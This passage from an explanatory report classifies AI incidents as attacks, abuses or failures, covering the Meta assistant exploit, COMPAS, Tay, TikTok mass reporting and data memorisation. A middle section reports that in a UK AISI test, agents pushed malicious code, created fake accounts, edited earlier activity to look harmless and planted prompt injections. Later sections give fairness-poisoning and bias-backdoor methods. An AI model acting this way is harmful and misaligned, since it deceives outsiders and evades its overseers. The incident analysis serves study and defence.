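| Recklessness | The party knew of the risk and went ahead | Tests show that the chatbot reveals other people's balances, and a manager launches it anyway |
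| Purpose | The party wanted the harm | An employee removes the identity check in order to steal customers' data |

Attacks and abuses require an adversary who acts on purpose. Every other incident is a failure, so the manager who ignored the tests gets the same label as the bank that was merely unlucky. This is the main weakness of the yes-or-no division, because the manager's conduct is arguably closer to the employee's than to an accident. Better testing would not have helped, since the bank had tested the chatbot and the manager ignored the result.

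The scale applies to each party rather than to the whole incident. In the Meta case the hackers acted with purpose, while Meta's position is less certain. Checking that a reset link goes to the right person is a basic precaution, so negligence is more plausible than accident. Meta had also foreseen this general kind of trouble. Allmendinger and colleagues quote its annual report of January 2026, in which Meta warned investors about "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". But recklessness would require evidence that someone at Meta knew about the missing check, which a general warning does not provide.

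A party can also move along the scale as it learns more. Meta says it did not know before 31 May that hackers were exploiting the assistant. Afterwards it did, so any further harm would be harder to excuse. Meta also says it disabled the tool on the day it identified the exploitation, but The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reported that hackers were still taking over accounts a day after the company declared the problem solved. Both could be true if some owners noticed late or if hackers still controlled accounts they had entered earlier, but the published reports do not show whether either happened.

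Outsiders usually lack this kind of evidence, because it is in test results, internal messages and meeting minutes. Hoffmann's default of treating unclear cases as unintentional therefore benefits companies that keep poor records or reveal little. Recording "unknown" as a separate value would help distinguish cases without evidence from proven accidents. The scale is also harder to apply to AI agents that break rules by themselves, since it is unclear what they intend, if anything.

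### One label or several?

Giving each incident a single label has advantages. The classes' shares add up to 100%, each incident has an obvious place in a table, and an organisation knows which team should take the lead. Allmendinger and colleagues needed this simplicity to compare thousands of incidents with companies' financial filings. They gave each incident one of 24 risk types and checked whether the company involved had disclosed that type before and after the incident. If they had given an incident several types, the company might have disclosed only some of them, and they would have needed another rule to decide whether that counted as disclosure.

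But a single label can be misleading once it is grouped with others. Allmendinger and colleagues classify the Meta incident as an attack, then combine attacks with errors and lack of robustness in a broader category called "system failures". They find that companies disclosed the risk types of 67% of incidents in this category. The grouping makes sense for their question, since both attacks on a company's system and errors by that system can cost its investors money. But because the 67% includes attacks, it doesn't show how often companies disclosed the risk types of failures without an adversary.

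Giving an incident several labels preserves more of what happened, which matters for prevention. If Meta had recorded its case only as an attack, it might have concentrated on finding the hackers and left similar faults in its other recovery systems. If it had recorded the case only as a failure, it might have fixed the check without looking for stolen accounts. In fact, Meta secured the affected accounts and began a review of account recovery across its platforms.

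When an incident can have several labels, the failure label can be applied so widely that it means little. Almost every successful attack exploits some weakness, and almost every abuse gets past a safeguard that could have been stronger, so counting each weakness as a failure would make nearly every incident one. A coder could instead reserve the label for cases where a system did not meet its developer's or deployer's own requirements, or lacked a precaution that similar organisations normally take. Meta's missing check qualifies, because Meta calls it a bug. For the fake celebrity recordings that 4chan users made with ElevenLabs' voice generator, a coder would need more evidence about what ElevenLabs had promised and what its competitors did at the time.

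For most purposes, it is best to record the whole chain of events, label each event, and mark one label as the main one for counting. Users can then choose a different main label if it suits their work. A security team might treat the Meta incident as an attack, and a regulator examining Meta's duty to protect accounts might treat it as a failure. This takes more work than assigning one label, and many press reports contain too little detail to support it. For those incidents, a single label and a note of what is unknown may be the most an editor can honestly record.

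## AI agents that do what attackers do

In the incidents so far, every adversary was a person or an organisation. But an AI agent can now deceive people or enter a computer system without permission while it carries out a harmless task. Suppose the bank asks an agent to collect an overdue payment. The customer doesn't answer the phone, so the agent guesses the password to the customer's email account and searches it for a new phone number. Nobody at the bank asked for this or wanted it.

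A human debt collector who did the same would be an intruder. But the three-way scheme defines an adversary as a party who intends harm or subversion, and it is unclear whether an AI agent can intend anything. Without an adversary, the break-in counts as a failure, as does a chatbot giving the wrong date for a loan payment. But it differs from ordinary agent mistakes such as the deletion of the Replit database, in which the agent misused access it already had.

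### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The best-documented case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 evaluation of hacking ability in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The institute made 122 runs with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking. The public cannot use the models in this configuration.

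In the most serious run, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software that the target might use. It searched GitHub for projects related to the challenge, picked one whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and submitted a malicious code change. It then created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also tried to plant prompt injections for other people's AI coding assistants. The maintainer rejected the change.

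On 28 July, the institute's security staff saw data leaving a test machine through the anonymity network Tor and stopped all the runs within an hour. A review found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, going back to 25 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

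Nobody told the agents to deceive anyone, but the institute's choices contributed to their behavior. The instructions did not forbid social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and no system monitored the runs in real time. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The prompt can't fully explain the behavior, because agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

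### The replays

Mythos 5's written reasoning had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", meaning characters invented for the test. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at the institute by replaying the run, as described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

During a long task, software periodically condenses an agent's earlier work into a summary, and the agent continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They also added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. The model continued its task from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another AI system without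 internet access simulated the results of its actions. Separately, the researchers asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the test's scope.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task with all 16 additions, it kept attacking in all 25 runs. After the researchers added a section to the summary that said "DO NOT ATTACK", it did so in only 3 of 25. These counts include runs in which the model only prepared an attack. The explicit ban therefore prevented most attacks, whereas evidence of harm changed only the model's answers. Testers should state such bans clearly, but they should also restrict internet access, because the ban failed in 12% of runs.

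When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying no. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers use AI assistants. It also argued, circularly, that the maintainer had to be part of the exercise because a proper exercise would never require an attack on a stranger. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training favoured conclusions that help a model finish its task, but they could not confirm this because they lacked the necessary details of Anthropic's training.

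They also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main explanation in its written reasoning.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
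| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The low rates are hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 might have attacked if the obstacles had been smaller. Newer Anthropic models often raised the possibility that they were in a test of alignment (whether a model reliably acts as intended), and they may behave worse when they don't suspect a test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might attack less often on the real internet, because in 89% of runs its reasoning stated, correctly, that the results of its actions were fabricated.

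Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October, the same day as the institute's investigation, accepts that Mythos 5's actions went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests. The institute's researchers say they cannot separate the two explanations, so it is too early to call the problem fixed.

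### Intrusions during Anthropic's tests

Agents have also broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in transcripts that this search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

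Treating a target as simulated is more understandable when the model's instructions describe it that way. Even so, Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic found the same bias in Mythos 5's reasoning in one of these cases. They add that Anthropic's system for reviewing transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the behaviour, because the model's reasoning made it look legitimate.

### Cause, conduct and result

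These events get different labels depending on whether one classifies the human cause, the agent's conduct or the result.

| Event | Human cause | Agent's conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI test | Failure: open internet access, no live monitoring and some faulty prompts | Attempted supply-chain attack, fake accounts and prompt injections | Near miss: the maintainer refused the code |
| Four earlier Claude cases | Failure: a misconfigured test network | Intrusion into other organisations' systems | Actual unauthorised access |

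The conduct column fits the three classes least well. In this scheme, an attack is an act against an AI system, and using AI to break into an ordinary network is an abuse. Mythos 5's malicious code targeted ordinary software, so it resembles an abuse, except that no person was misusing the AI. Its prompt injections targeted AI coding assistants, so they were attacks in the strict sense, though without a human adversary.

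How these cases are classified depends on the definition of an incident. Under the AI Incident Database's guide, the malicious code is near harm because the maintainer, rather than a safeguard in the agent, stopped it. The OECD would call it a hazard, unless deceiving the maintainer counted as a harm in itself. The bank's collection agent is harder to classify because, even if it only looked up a telephone number, the person classifying the case would have to decide whether reading someone's email without permission is a harm in itself.

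Each label is useful to somebody. The institute has to deal with the cause, so it is tightening internet access and introducing live monitoring. A software maintainer has to deal with the conduct, and should review a suspicious change the same way whether a criminal or an AI agent submitted it. A database editor uses the result to decide whether and how to count the event.

### The MIT causal taxonomy

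One existing scheme has a place for an AI system that does harm deliberately. The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) collects descriptions of AI risks from other publications and classifies their causes by three variables:

- Entity: whether the main cause is a human, an AI system or something else.
- Intent: whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal.
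- Timing: whether the risk arises before or after deployment, which here means use by end users and not only by developers.

The first two variables produce four main combinations, which the invented bank can illustrate.

| | Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|
| Human | A fraudster uses the chatbot to write a scam message | An engineer mistakenly gives the chatbot access to every account |
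| AI | The collection agent breaks into a customer's email | The chatbot gives the wrong payment date |

The three-way scheme classes both the agent's break-in and the chatbot's wrong date as failures. The "AI, intentional" cell separates them, which is helpful because they need different remedies. More accurate answers would not stop an agent from breaking into email accounts, and a more capable agent might be better at it.

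But the cell assumes that an AI system has goals and expects certain outcomes, and that one party is the main cause. In the AISI case, a coder would have to choose between the model and the people who left its internet access open. If the model treated the maintainer as simulated, it arguably didn't expect to harm a real person, although it clearly planned to get the malicious code approved. Timing is also hard to code, because Anthropic had deployed Mythos 5 in June, but the institute was testing a version without the usual filters.

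Sidhu and colleagues trace the taxonomy to a 2016 classification of pathways to dangerous AI, and ask whether schemes designed for future risks can be adapted to past incidents. Incident counts suggest that this taxonomy needs some adaptation. The AI Incident Database has automatically generated classifications for 988 incidents. The main cause is AI in 699, a human in 281 and something else in 8, and 416 of the 988 are intentional. Even if all 289 incidents with a main cause other than AI were intentional, at least 127 incidents (13%) would still be in the "AI, intentional" cell.

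Very few of these incidents can involve agents acting against people's wishes. A second MIT taxonomy sorts the same incidents by type of risk. Its category for AI safety, failures and limitations contains 261 incidents, 253 of them in the subcategory for lack of capability or robustness. That leaves at most eight for all the other subcategories, including "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values".

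The definitions probably explain the difference. They count harmful content as an action by the AI system, and their example of an intentional risk is an AI that somebody programmed to deceive. A deepfake scam could therefore count as "AI, intentional" even though the intent was the fraudster's. Using the cell to count agents like Mythos 5 would greatly overestimate their number.

### The Agent Incident Registry

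In the Agent Incident Registry, released in September 2026, Kumar and colleagues record separately who or what acted, how the event became public and whether a real party suffered a consequence. They do not try to determine what an agent intended. An agent acted in 380 of the registry's 487 records. In 69 the AI system was the target, in 36 a person acted on its output, and in two someone only got a response from it.

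An agent acted in 82 of the registry's 92 safety failures (events that no adversary triggered), and 77 of those 82 did real harm. Examples include destructive commands, material published without instruction, and malfunctioning physical machines. The classification depends on whether an adversary triggered the event, which a coder can often establish from records of the agent's instructions and inputs.

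By these rules, the main sequence of events in the AISI test would probably count as a safety failure in which an agent acted and no real harm followed. A coder might consider "research demonstration" because it happened in a test, but the institute was measuring hacking skill, not trying to show that agents would deceive strangers. The "safety failure" label puts a campaign of fake accounts in the same class as an accidentally deleted database, so a researcher interested in deception would have to look at the registry's more detailed fields on mechanisms and consequences.

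It is also not always obvious who acted. Kumar and colleagues marked the role as debatable in 113 records. Real harm occurred in 33% of the records in which an agent acted, or 32% if the debatable ones are left out. Reassigning the debatable records in the most extreme ways gives a range of 27% to 42%. However, one person assigned or settled the original labels, and the second reviewer could see them, so there is no independent measure of how often two coders would agree.

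### Should anyone say that a model intends harm?

Most of the evidence about Mythos 5's intentions is its written reasoning and its answers to questions. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that both come from the model under investigation and that it is unclear how to verify them. The institute's technical report, which Willison quotes, says it is "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" that its targets were real people.

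The replays don't settle the matter. When a person says that an attack would hurt a stranger and then carries it out, we normally infer that they knew what they were doing. A model may do the same thing because its safety training worked on direct questions but carried over poorly to long, difficult tasks. The researchers suggest this explanation but could not test it. Calling the model an adversary could also draw attention away from the people who trained it, gave it internet access and failed to watch it.

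A coder can describe an agent's conduct without deciding whether the model has intentions. For each event, the coder can record what the agent did, whether anyone asked for it, whether its instructions forbade it, and whether it continued after receiving contrary information. In the AISI case, the agent created accounts under false identities and submitted malicious code. Nobody had asked for this, and its instructions had not specifically forbidden it. In the replays, the model continued despite evidence that the maintainer was real, but usually stopped when the summary contained an explicit ban. These facts are enough to identify possible remedies, and they would also help in applying laws that refer to loss of control over a model.

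This reply is mostly convincing, though some words for conduct already imply intent. To "deceive" someone usually means to mislead them on purpose, so a cautious coder might write "created four accounts under invented names" and leave the interpretation to others. The coder also has to check what the agent had read. An agent that follows a prompt injection may behave exactly like one that breaks the rules unprompted, but the event belongs under attacks because a human attacker wrote the injection. The messages that one agent left for others in the AISI test are harder to classify, because later agents followed instructions that came from outside their task but that no human had written.

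## How attacks, abuses and failures each produce discrimination

Discrimination is a kind of harm that an attack, an abuse or a failure can cause. One measure of it is the gap between two groups' false positive rates. A group's false positive rate is the share of its innocent cases that the system flags.

Suppose the bank's payment model checks 1,000 payments from each of two customer groups. In each group, 900 payments are legitimate and 100 are fraudulent, and the model catches 80 of the fraudulent ones. The table shows how the model treats the legitimate payments in two months.

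| | Honest payments blocked, group A | Honest payments blocked, group B | Gap | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 45 of 900 (5%) | 45 of 900 (5%) | 0 points | 93.5% |
| June | 9 of 900 (1%) | 81 of 900 (9%) | 8 points | 93.5% |

Each month the model blocks 90 honest payments and misses 40 frauds, a total of 130 errors. Its accuracy therefore stays the same, but in June it blocks honest payments from group B nine times as often as those from group A.

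Any of the three classes could explain the change. It was a failure if the bank retrained the model on data that happened to include few honest payments from group B. It was an attack if an outsider secretly added falsely labelled payments to that data, and an abuse if a manager who wanted to drive group B away set a stricter threshold for it. The gap is 8 points in each case, so its size alone doesn't show the cause. The gap doesn't prove discrimination either, because people disagree about when unequal treatment is justified.

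### Failure: the COMPAS risk scores

COMPAS is software that predicts whether a defendant will offend again. Courts in parts of the United States have used it in decisions about bail and sentencing. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that COMPAS does not use race as an input. Other inputs can still lead to different results for different groups.

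In 2016 the investigative news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS recidivism scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with police and court records from the two years after they were scored. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a medium or high score as "higher risk" and gives these figures.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51.4%) | 966 of 2,454 (39.4%) |
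| False positives: not arrested again, but rated higher risk | 805 of 1,795 (44.8%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
| False negatives: arrested again, but rated low risk | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) |
| Rated higher risk and arrested again | 1,369 of 2,174 (63.0%) | 505 of 854 (59.1%) |

The gap in false positive rates is about 21 points. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the test was unbiased because it was equally predictive for both groups. The last row supports this, since a higher-risk rating was followed by a new arrest about as often for black defendants as for white ones.

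Both sets of figures can be right because the rates depend on one another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses an identity that Chouldechova published in 2017:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that is arrested again, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the share of defendants rated higher-risk who are arrested again. If COMPAS had a PPV of 61% and an FNR of 37% for both groups, its FPR would still be about 43% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants, because p differs between the groups. According to *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), a tool can equalise all three rates only if the groups reoffend equally often or it predicts reoffending perfectly.

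*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that COMPAS scores could keep the same meaning for each group while the high-risk and low-risk recommendations had equal error rates. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that reducing false positives need not mean more false negatives. But equal error rates are not always an improvement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example in which the false positive rate is 26.7% for one group and 9.3% for the other. It closes the gap by lowering the second group's threshold until that group's rate reaches 26.9%. More people in the second group are then wrongly flagged, and no one in the first group is helped.

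The choice of measure should depend on how people use the score. A judge wants to know how likely a defendant rated higher-risk is to reoffend, which is the figure Northpointe emphasised. A defendant who would not reoffend wants to know the chance of being wrongly rated higher-risk, which is the false positive rate. When the score can help keep that person in jail, the case for counting the 21-point gap as a harm is strong.

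The data record arrests, and police may not arrest people from each group equally often for the same conduct. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error that had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affected predictive values but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

Error rates also don't show what judges did with the scores. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely related to outcomes for people. Hoffmann provides some direct evidence in this case, reporting that one judge admitted, after a sentence was reduced on appeal, that the COMPAS score had increased the original sentence.

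Hoffmann classifies COMPAS as an AI failure. If Northpointe is right that the tool worked properly, the harm came from how courts used it, which would be closer to integration harm. Either way, there was no adversary, so COMPAS remains a failure in the three-way scheme.

### Attack: the Tay chatbot

Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users poisoned in 2016, is the three-way scheme's original example of an attack that led to discrimination. According to the O'Reilly chapter, Tay posted 96,000 tweets in the 16 hours before Microsoft shut it down. Its designers had prepared fixed answers on some controversial subjects, but these did not stop the attack.

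Data poisoning may not explain all of Tay's offensive tweets. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) reported that users produced some of them by asking Tay to repeat their words, while Tay composed others itself. A chatbot can repeat a sentence without any change to what it has learned. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack" that exploited a vulnerability, but did not disclose the exact flaw. Data poisoning and requests to repeat text both count as attacks on integrity, because users deliberately made the chatbot behave in ways its operator did not want.

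Tay's discrimination was in what it wrote about people. It made no decisions about who was guilty or creditworthy, so the false positive gap doesn't suit it. A tester could instead send a chatbot matched questions about different groups and count how many answers insult each group.

### Poisoning a model to make it unfair

Tay's tweets were public, so everyone could see that something had gone wrong. A quieter attacker could make a model treat one group worse while keeping its overall accuracy high. Researchers describe this as an optimisation problem with two levels:

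choose P to maximise G(θ\*), where θ\* is the θ that minimises T(D ∪ P, θ)

D is the genuine training data, P is the set of poisoned records, and θ is the model's parameters. T is the training loss, a measure of error that the developer's software tries to minimize. G measures the disparity between the groups on separate data. The inner level is ordinary training by a developer who doesn't know that P is poisoned. At the outer level, the attacker chooses P by predicting its effect on training. To stay hidden, the attacker can also require that accuracy not fall below a certain level.

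Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, developed an early attack of this kind. For G, they labelled everyone in the disadvantaged group as deserving the good outcome and everyone in the advantaged group as not deserving it. They then maximised the model's error against these labels, which pushes the first group towards the bad outcome and the second towards the good one. They created each poisoned record as follows:

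1. Take a real record and reverse its label, for example from "repaid" to "defaulted".
2. Train the model with this record included.
3. Calculate which small change to the record's other values would increase G the most.
4. Make the change, keeping every value within the range found in real data, and repeat from step 2 until G stops rising.

Solans and colleagues tested the attack on COMPAS data about 6,167 people. In one version, the attacker knew the training data and the model. In the other, the attacker had only similar data and used it to build a substitute model for planning the attack. Both versions made the target model less fair and affected its accuracy less. The second version's effects became erratic once poisoned records exceeded about 20%, and it sometimes reduced accuracy enough for a developer to notice easily. The attack had less effect on decision trees and random forests,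 which classify cases through a series of branching questions, than on the other models tested.

In the same study, an ordinary poisoning attack that aimed only to reduce accuracy affected fairness much less. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020) likewise found that attacks on accuracy do not necessarily damage fairness. A defence that works against one kind of attack may therefore not detect the other.

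*Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) shows how much an attacker may have to give up to stay hidden. Their attack pushes a model towards deciding by group alone. It finds real records that the current model does not classify this way, adds copies labelled according to group, and repeats the process. They tested it on three datasets and four types of model, with gender as the group, and compared it with older methods, including an "anchoring" attack that places poisoned records close to real people of the same group but gives those records the opposite label.

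Their main disparity measure, the equalised odds difference, is the larger of the gap in false positive rates and the gap in true positive rates (the share of genuine positive cases that the model identifies). The table shows results on COMPAS data when the attacker added as many poisoned records as there were genuine ones. For the anchoring attack, it uses the version that selects poisoned data to preserve accuracy.

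| Attack | Model | Change in accuracy | Change in disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Logistic regression | −0.3 points | +33.6 points |
| Anchoring | Decision tree | −1.3 points | −5.0 points |
| Chan and Tong | Logistic regression | −28.1 points | +77.0 points |
| Chan and Tong | Decision tree | −30.6 points | +77.5 points |

The newer attack did more damage and worked on more types of model. However, a developer would probably not release a model that had lost 28 points of accuracy. The older attack is more worrying for logistic regression, because it created a large disparity while barely reducing accuracy. But it made the decision tree slightly fairer, so an attacker would need to know or guess the type of model. Few attackers could supply half of a bank's training data, so these results are closer to a worst case than to a typical attack.

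Fairness methods do not remove the danger. Van, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, developed attacks that also work on models trained to meet fairness requirements. When organisations train a shared model by each working on their own data and combining the results, a dishonest participant can also attack it. *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (2025) describes an attack that such a participant can hide within its ordinary training. *Fairis* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports that this attack increased disparity by as much as 90%, enough to turn a 10-point gap into a 19-point gap, and that an existing fairness method did not contain it.

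The adversary can also be the developer. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) studied malicious developers who train a language model to express a bias when a certain phrase or subject comes up. Planting a negative bias was generally more successful than planting a positive one, and the models largely kept their usefulness. Computer scientists call this an attack, but under the three-way scheme, a developer that deliberately biases its own product commits an abuse, specifically harm by design. If another company unknowingly builds a service on that model, the developer has also attacked the service.

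### Denying a service to one group

An attack on availability can cut off one group while the service runs normally for everyone else.

Suppose the bank lends in any postcode where at least 85% of past borrowers repaid. In one postcode, where most residents belong to a minority, 90 of 100 past borrowers repaid. An attacker adds ten fake borrowers who defaulted. The repayment rate falls to 90 out of 110, or 82%, and the bank stops lending there.

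If 100 of the bank's next 10,000 applicants come from the postcode, and 90% of all applicants would repay, the bank's accuracy falls only from 90% to 89.2%, but 90 people who would have repaid can't get a loan. With a smaller group, accuracy would fall even less. The bank may not notice the fall, since rejected applicants never get the chance to repay.

An attacker can also make the denial depend on a trigger. *Anchoring Bias* (2026) describes a backdoor for models that process both images and text. On ordinary inputs, the model is about equally accurate for both groups. When the input contains the trigger, accuracy drops for one group and stays the same for the other. For example, a face check could work for everyone on ordinary pictures but reject only older customers when the picture contains a certain mark. A routine fairness test would not find this unless the test pictures contained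 the mark.

*Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) presents an attack that exploits biases already present in a deployed model, even when the attacker can't access its weights or training data. An accidental bias can therefore be a security weakness as well as a source of unfairness. In such a case, the original bias is a failure and exploiting it is an attack.

### Abuse: false reports on TikTok

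People can also cause discrimination by using a system's ordinary features. TikTok lets users report videos that they think break its rules. In mass reporting, many people report the same video or creator, or one person uses software to send many reports.

In *TikTok Deleted My Account Because I'm a Latina Trans Woman*, Montoya (2020), a creator with more than 300,000 followers, wrote that trolls had repeatedly reported her videos on false grounds. TikTok removed many of them, then restored most after she appealed. She believed that the removals still counted against her account, which TikTok deleted in December 2020 after a report about a video of her injecting oestrogen. She opened a new account, but when she streamed live in a tank top, a troll reported her and TikTok banned her from streaming for 24 hours for "serious pornography".

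Her article is the only report behind the AI Incident Database's *Online Trolls Allegedly Abused TikTok's Automated Content Reporting System*, which Hoffmann credits to Patrick Hall, one of the creators of the three-way scheme. Montoya thought that enough reports would remove a video automatically, and Hoffmann gives a similar explanation. TikTok (2026) disputes this. It said in April 2026 that it acts on rule violations, "not the number of reports we have received", and that it had restored fewer than 5% of removed videos in the last quarter of 2025.

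Other evidence is mixed. For *'I need my girlfriend off TikTok'* (2021), Los Angeles Times reporters spoke to people who wrote or used mass-reporting software. One programmer said his tool worked only on videos that broke the rules, while another said his had removed videos that broke no rules until TikTok fixed a bug. Black, transgender and Jewish creators suspected that mass-reporting campaigns had targeted them, but outsiders could not check this without access to TikTok's moderation system. The Star's *TikTok's Black creators say unfair-treatment complaints ignored* (2021) noted that data on whether Black creators faced more removals was hard to find. Sugebo (2026), in *When AI moderation becomes a weapon*, describes similar complaints from Ethiopian creators, including unverified claims that people sell mass reporting as a service.

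Discrimination could occur even if TikTok's description is accurate. Suppose moderators review only reported posts and wrongly remove 2% of the innocent ones, regardless of who posted them. If trolls report half of one group's innocent posts and ordinary users report 1% of everyone else's, moderators will wrongly remove 1% of the targeted group's innocent posts and 0.02% of everyone else's. The false positive rate is fifty times higher for the targeted group, even though the moderators treat every post they review the same way.

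TikTok's 5% figure doesn't rule this out. It is a worldwide average, so the rate for a small group could be much higher, and it includes only mistakes that TikTok corrected. A correction can also come too late. A gaming creator told the Los Angeles Times that he won most of his appeals, but by then his videos had been down for 48 to 72 hours and might have missed a trend.

If the false reports worked, they were an attack on the moderation system as well as misuse. The incident database automatically labels the main cause "AI" and the intent "Unintentional", although trolls intentionally misreported content, according to the description on the same page. A researcher who used these labels to find deliberate discrimination would miss the case. The labels would better fit the incident in AI Incident Database's *TikTok content creators*, an allegation that account suggestions reinforced racial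 bias through feedback loops, with no adversary involved.

### How a deliberate bias can go unnoticed

Suppose the bank has a security team that watches for drops in accuracy and a fairness team that looks for accidental bias. If an attacker caused the June figures at the start of this section, the security team would see the same 93.5% accuracy as in January and have no reason to investigate. The fairness team would have found no gap if it had tested the model only in January.

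Even if the fairness team tests the model again in June, it may look for the wrong cause. Solans and colleagues note that most fairness methods assume a well-meaning developer. If the team concludes that the bank has too little data about group B, it may collect more from the source the attacker controls.

The bank could reduce this risk by measuring error rates for each group whenever it retrains the model, and by having the security team investigate any sudden change. The two teams could then identify the new records, remove those from suspicious sources and retrain. If the gap in error rates between groups disappears, those records probably caused it, though someone would still have to establish whether a person planted them or a supplier made a mistake.

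Measuring error rates by group has limits. With only 50 honest payments from group B, the difference between a 5% and a 9% false positive rate is two payments, which could easily be due to chance. The bank also has to choose which groups to compare, and a test for gender discrimination may not detect discrimination by disability. A model with a backdoor could pass all of these tests if the test data didn't contain the trigger.

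Mass reporting can harm a group without any change to the model or its training data, so it requires a different check. A platform would need to look at the people making the reports, including whether the same accounts keep reporting the same creators and how many of their reports are false.

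## How privacy is lost through attacks, abuses and failures

An AI system can expose personal data when a model trains on it, when people type more of it into a chatbot, and when someone uses the model's output. The table follows customers' data through the invented bank.

| Where the data is | Failure | Attack | Abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The chatbot memorises an address from old emails and gives it to another customer | An outsider works out from a model's answers that a certain person's record was in the data | A manager trains a model on payment records to find out which employees are seeing a doctor |
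| Conversations | A "share" button makes chats searchable on the web | A hacker steals stored chats | An employee has AI search customers' chats for secrets to use as blackmail |
| Output | A summary of one customer's account includes another's debts | An injected instruction makes the chatbot send a balance to a stranger | A fraudster has AI match customers' photos to their social media accounts |

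### Failure: text that models memorise

Developers train large language models on text from across the internet, including people's addresses. Specialised medical models often learn from patient records. As *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) explains, both kinds of model can later repeat what they learned. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) gives a broad definition of memorisation, under which a model has memorised an example if someone can use the model to find out whether it was trained on that example.

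In the usual, stricter test, researchers give the model the first 50 of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from a known training text and count a success only if it produces the other 50 exactly. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), success rises with model size and with how often the text appears in the training data, although researchers have also extracted rare and sensitive passages.

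Models also reproduce text when nobody is trying to extract it. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) compared answers to ordinary requests with text on the public internet. In the most extreme cases, nearly 100% of an answer matched existing text, often in pieces from several sources. That text was already public, but a chatbot can show it to people who would never have found it.

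In May 2026 Gizmodo described a software developer in Israel who started getting customer service calls after Google's Gemini gave out his phone number. The reporter asked ChatGPT for their own number and got a real one that was a few years out of date. It is unproven that such numbers come from training data, as people assume, and a chatbot that can search the web might find them online.

### Failure: shared Grok chats in search results

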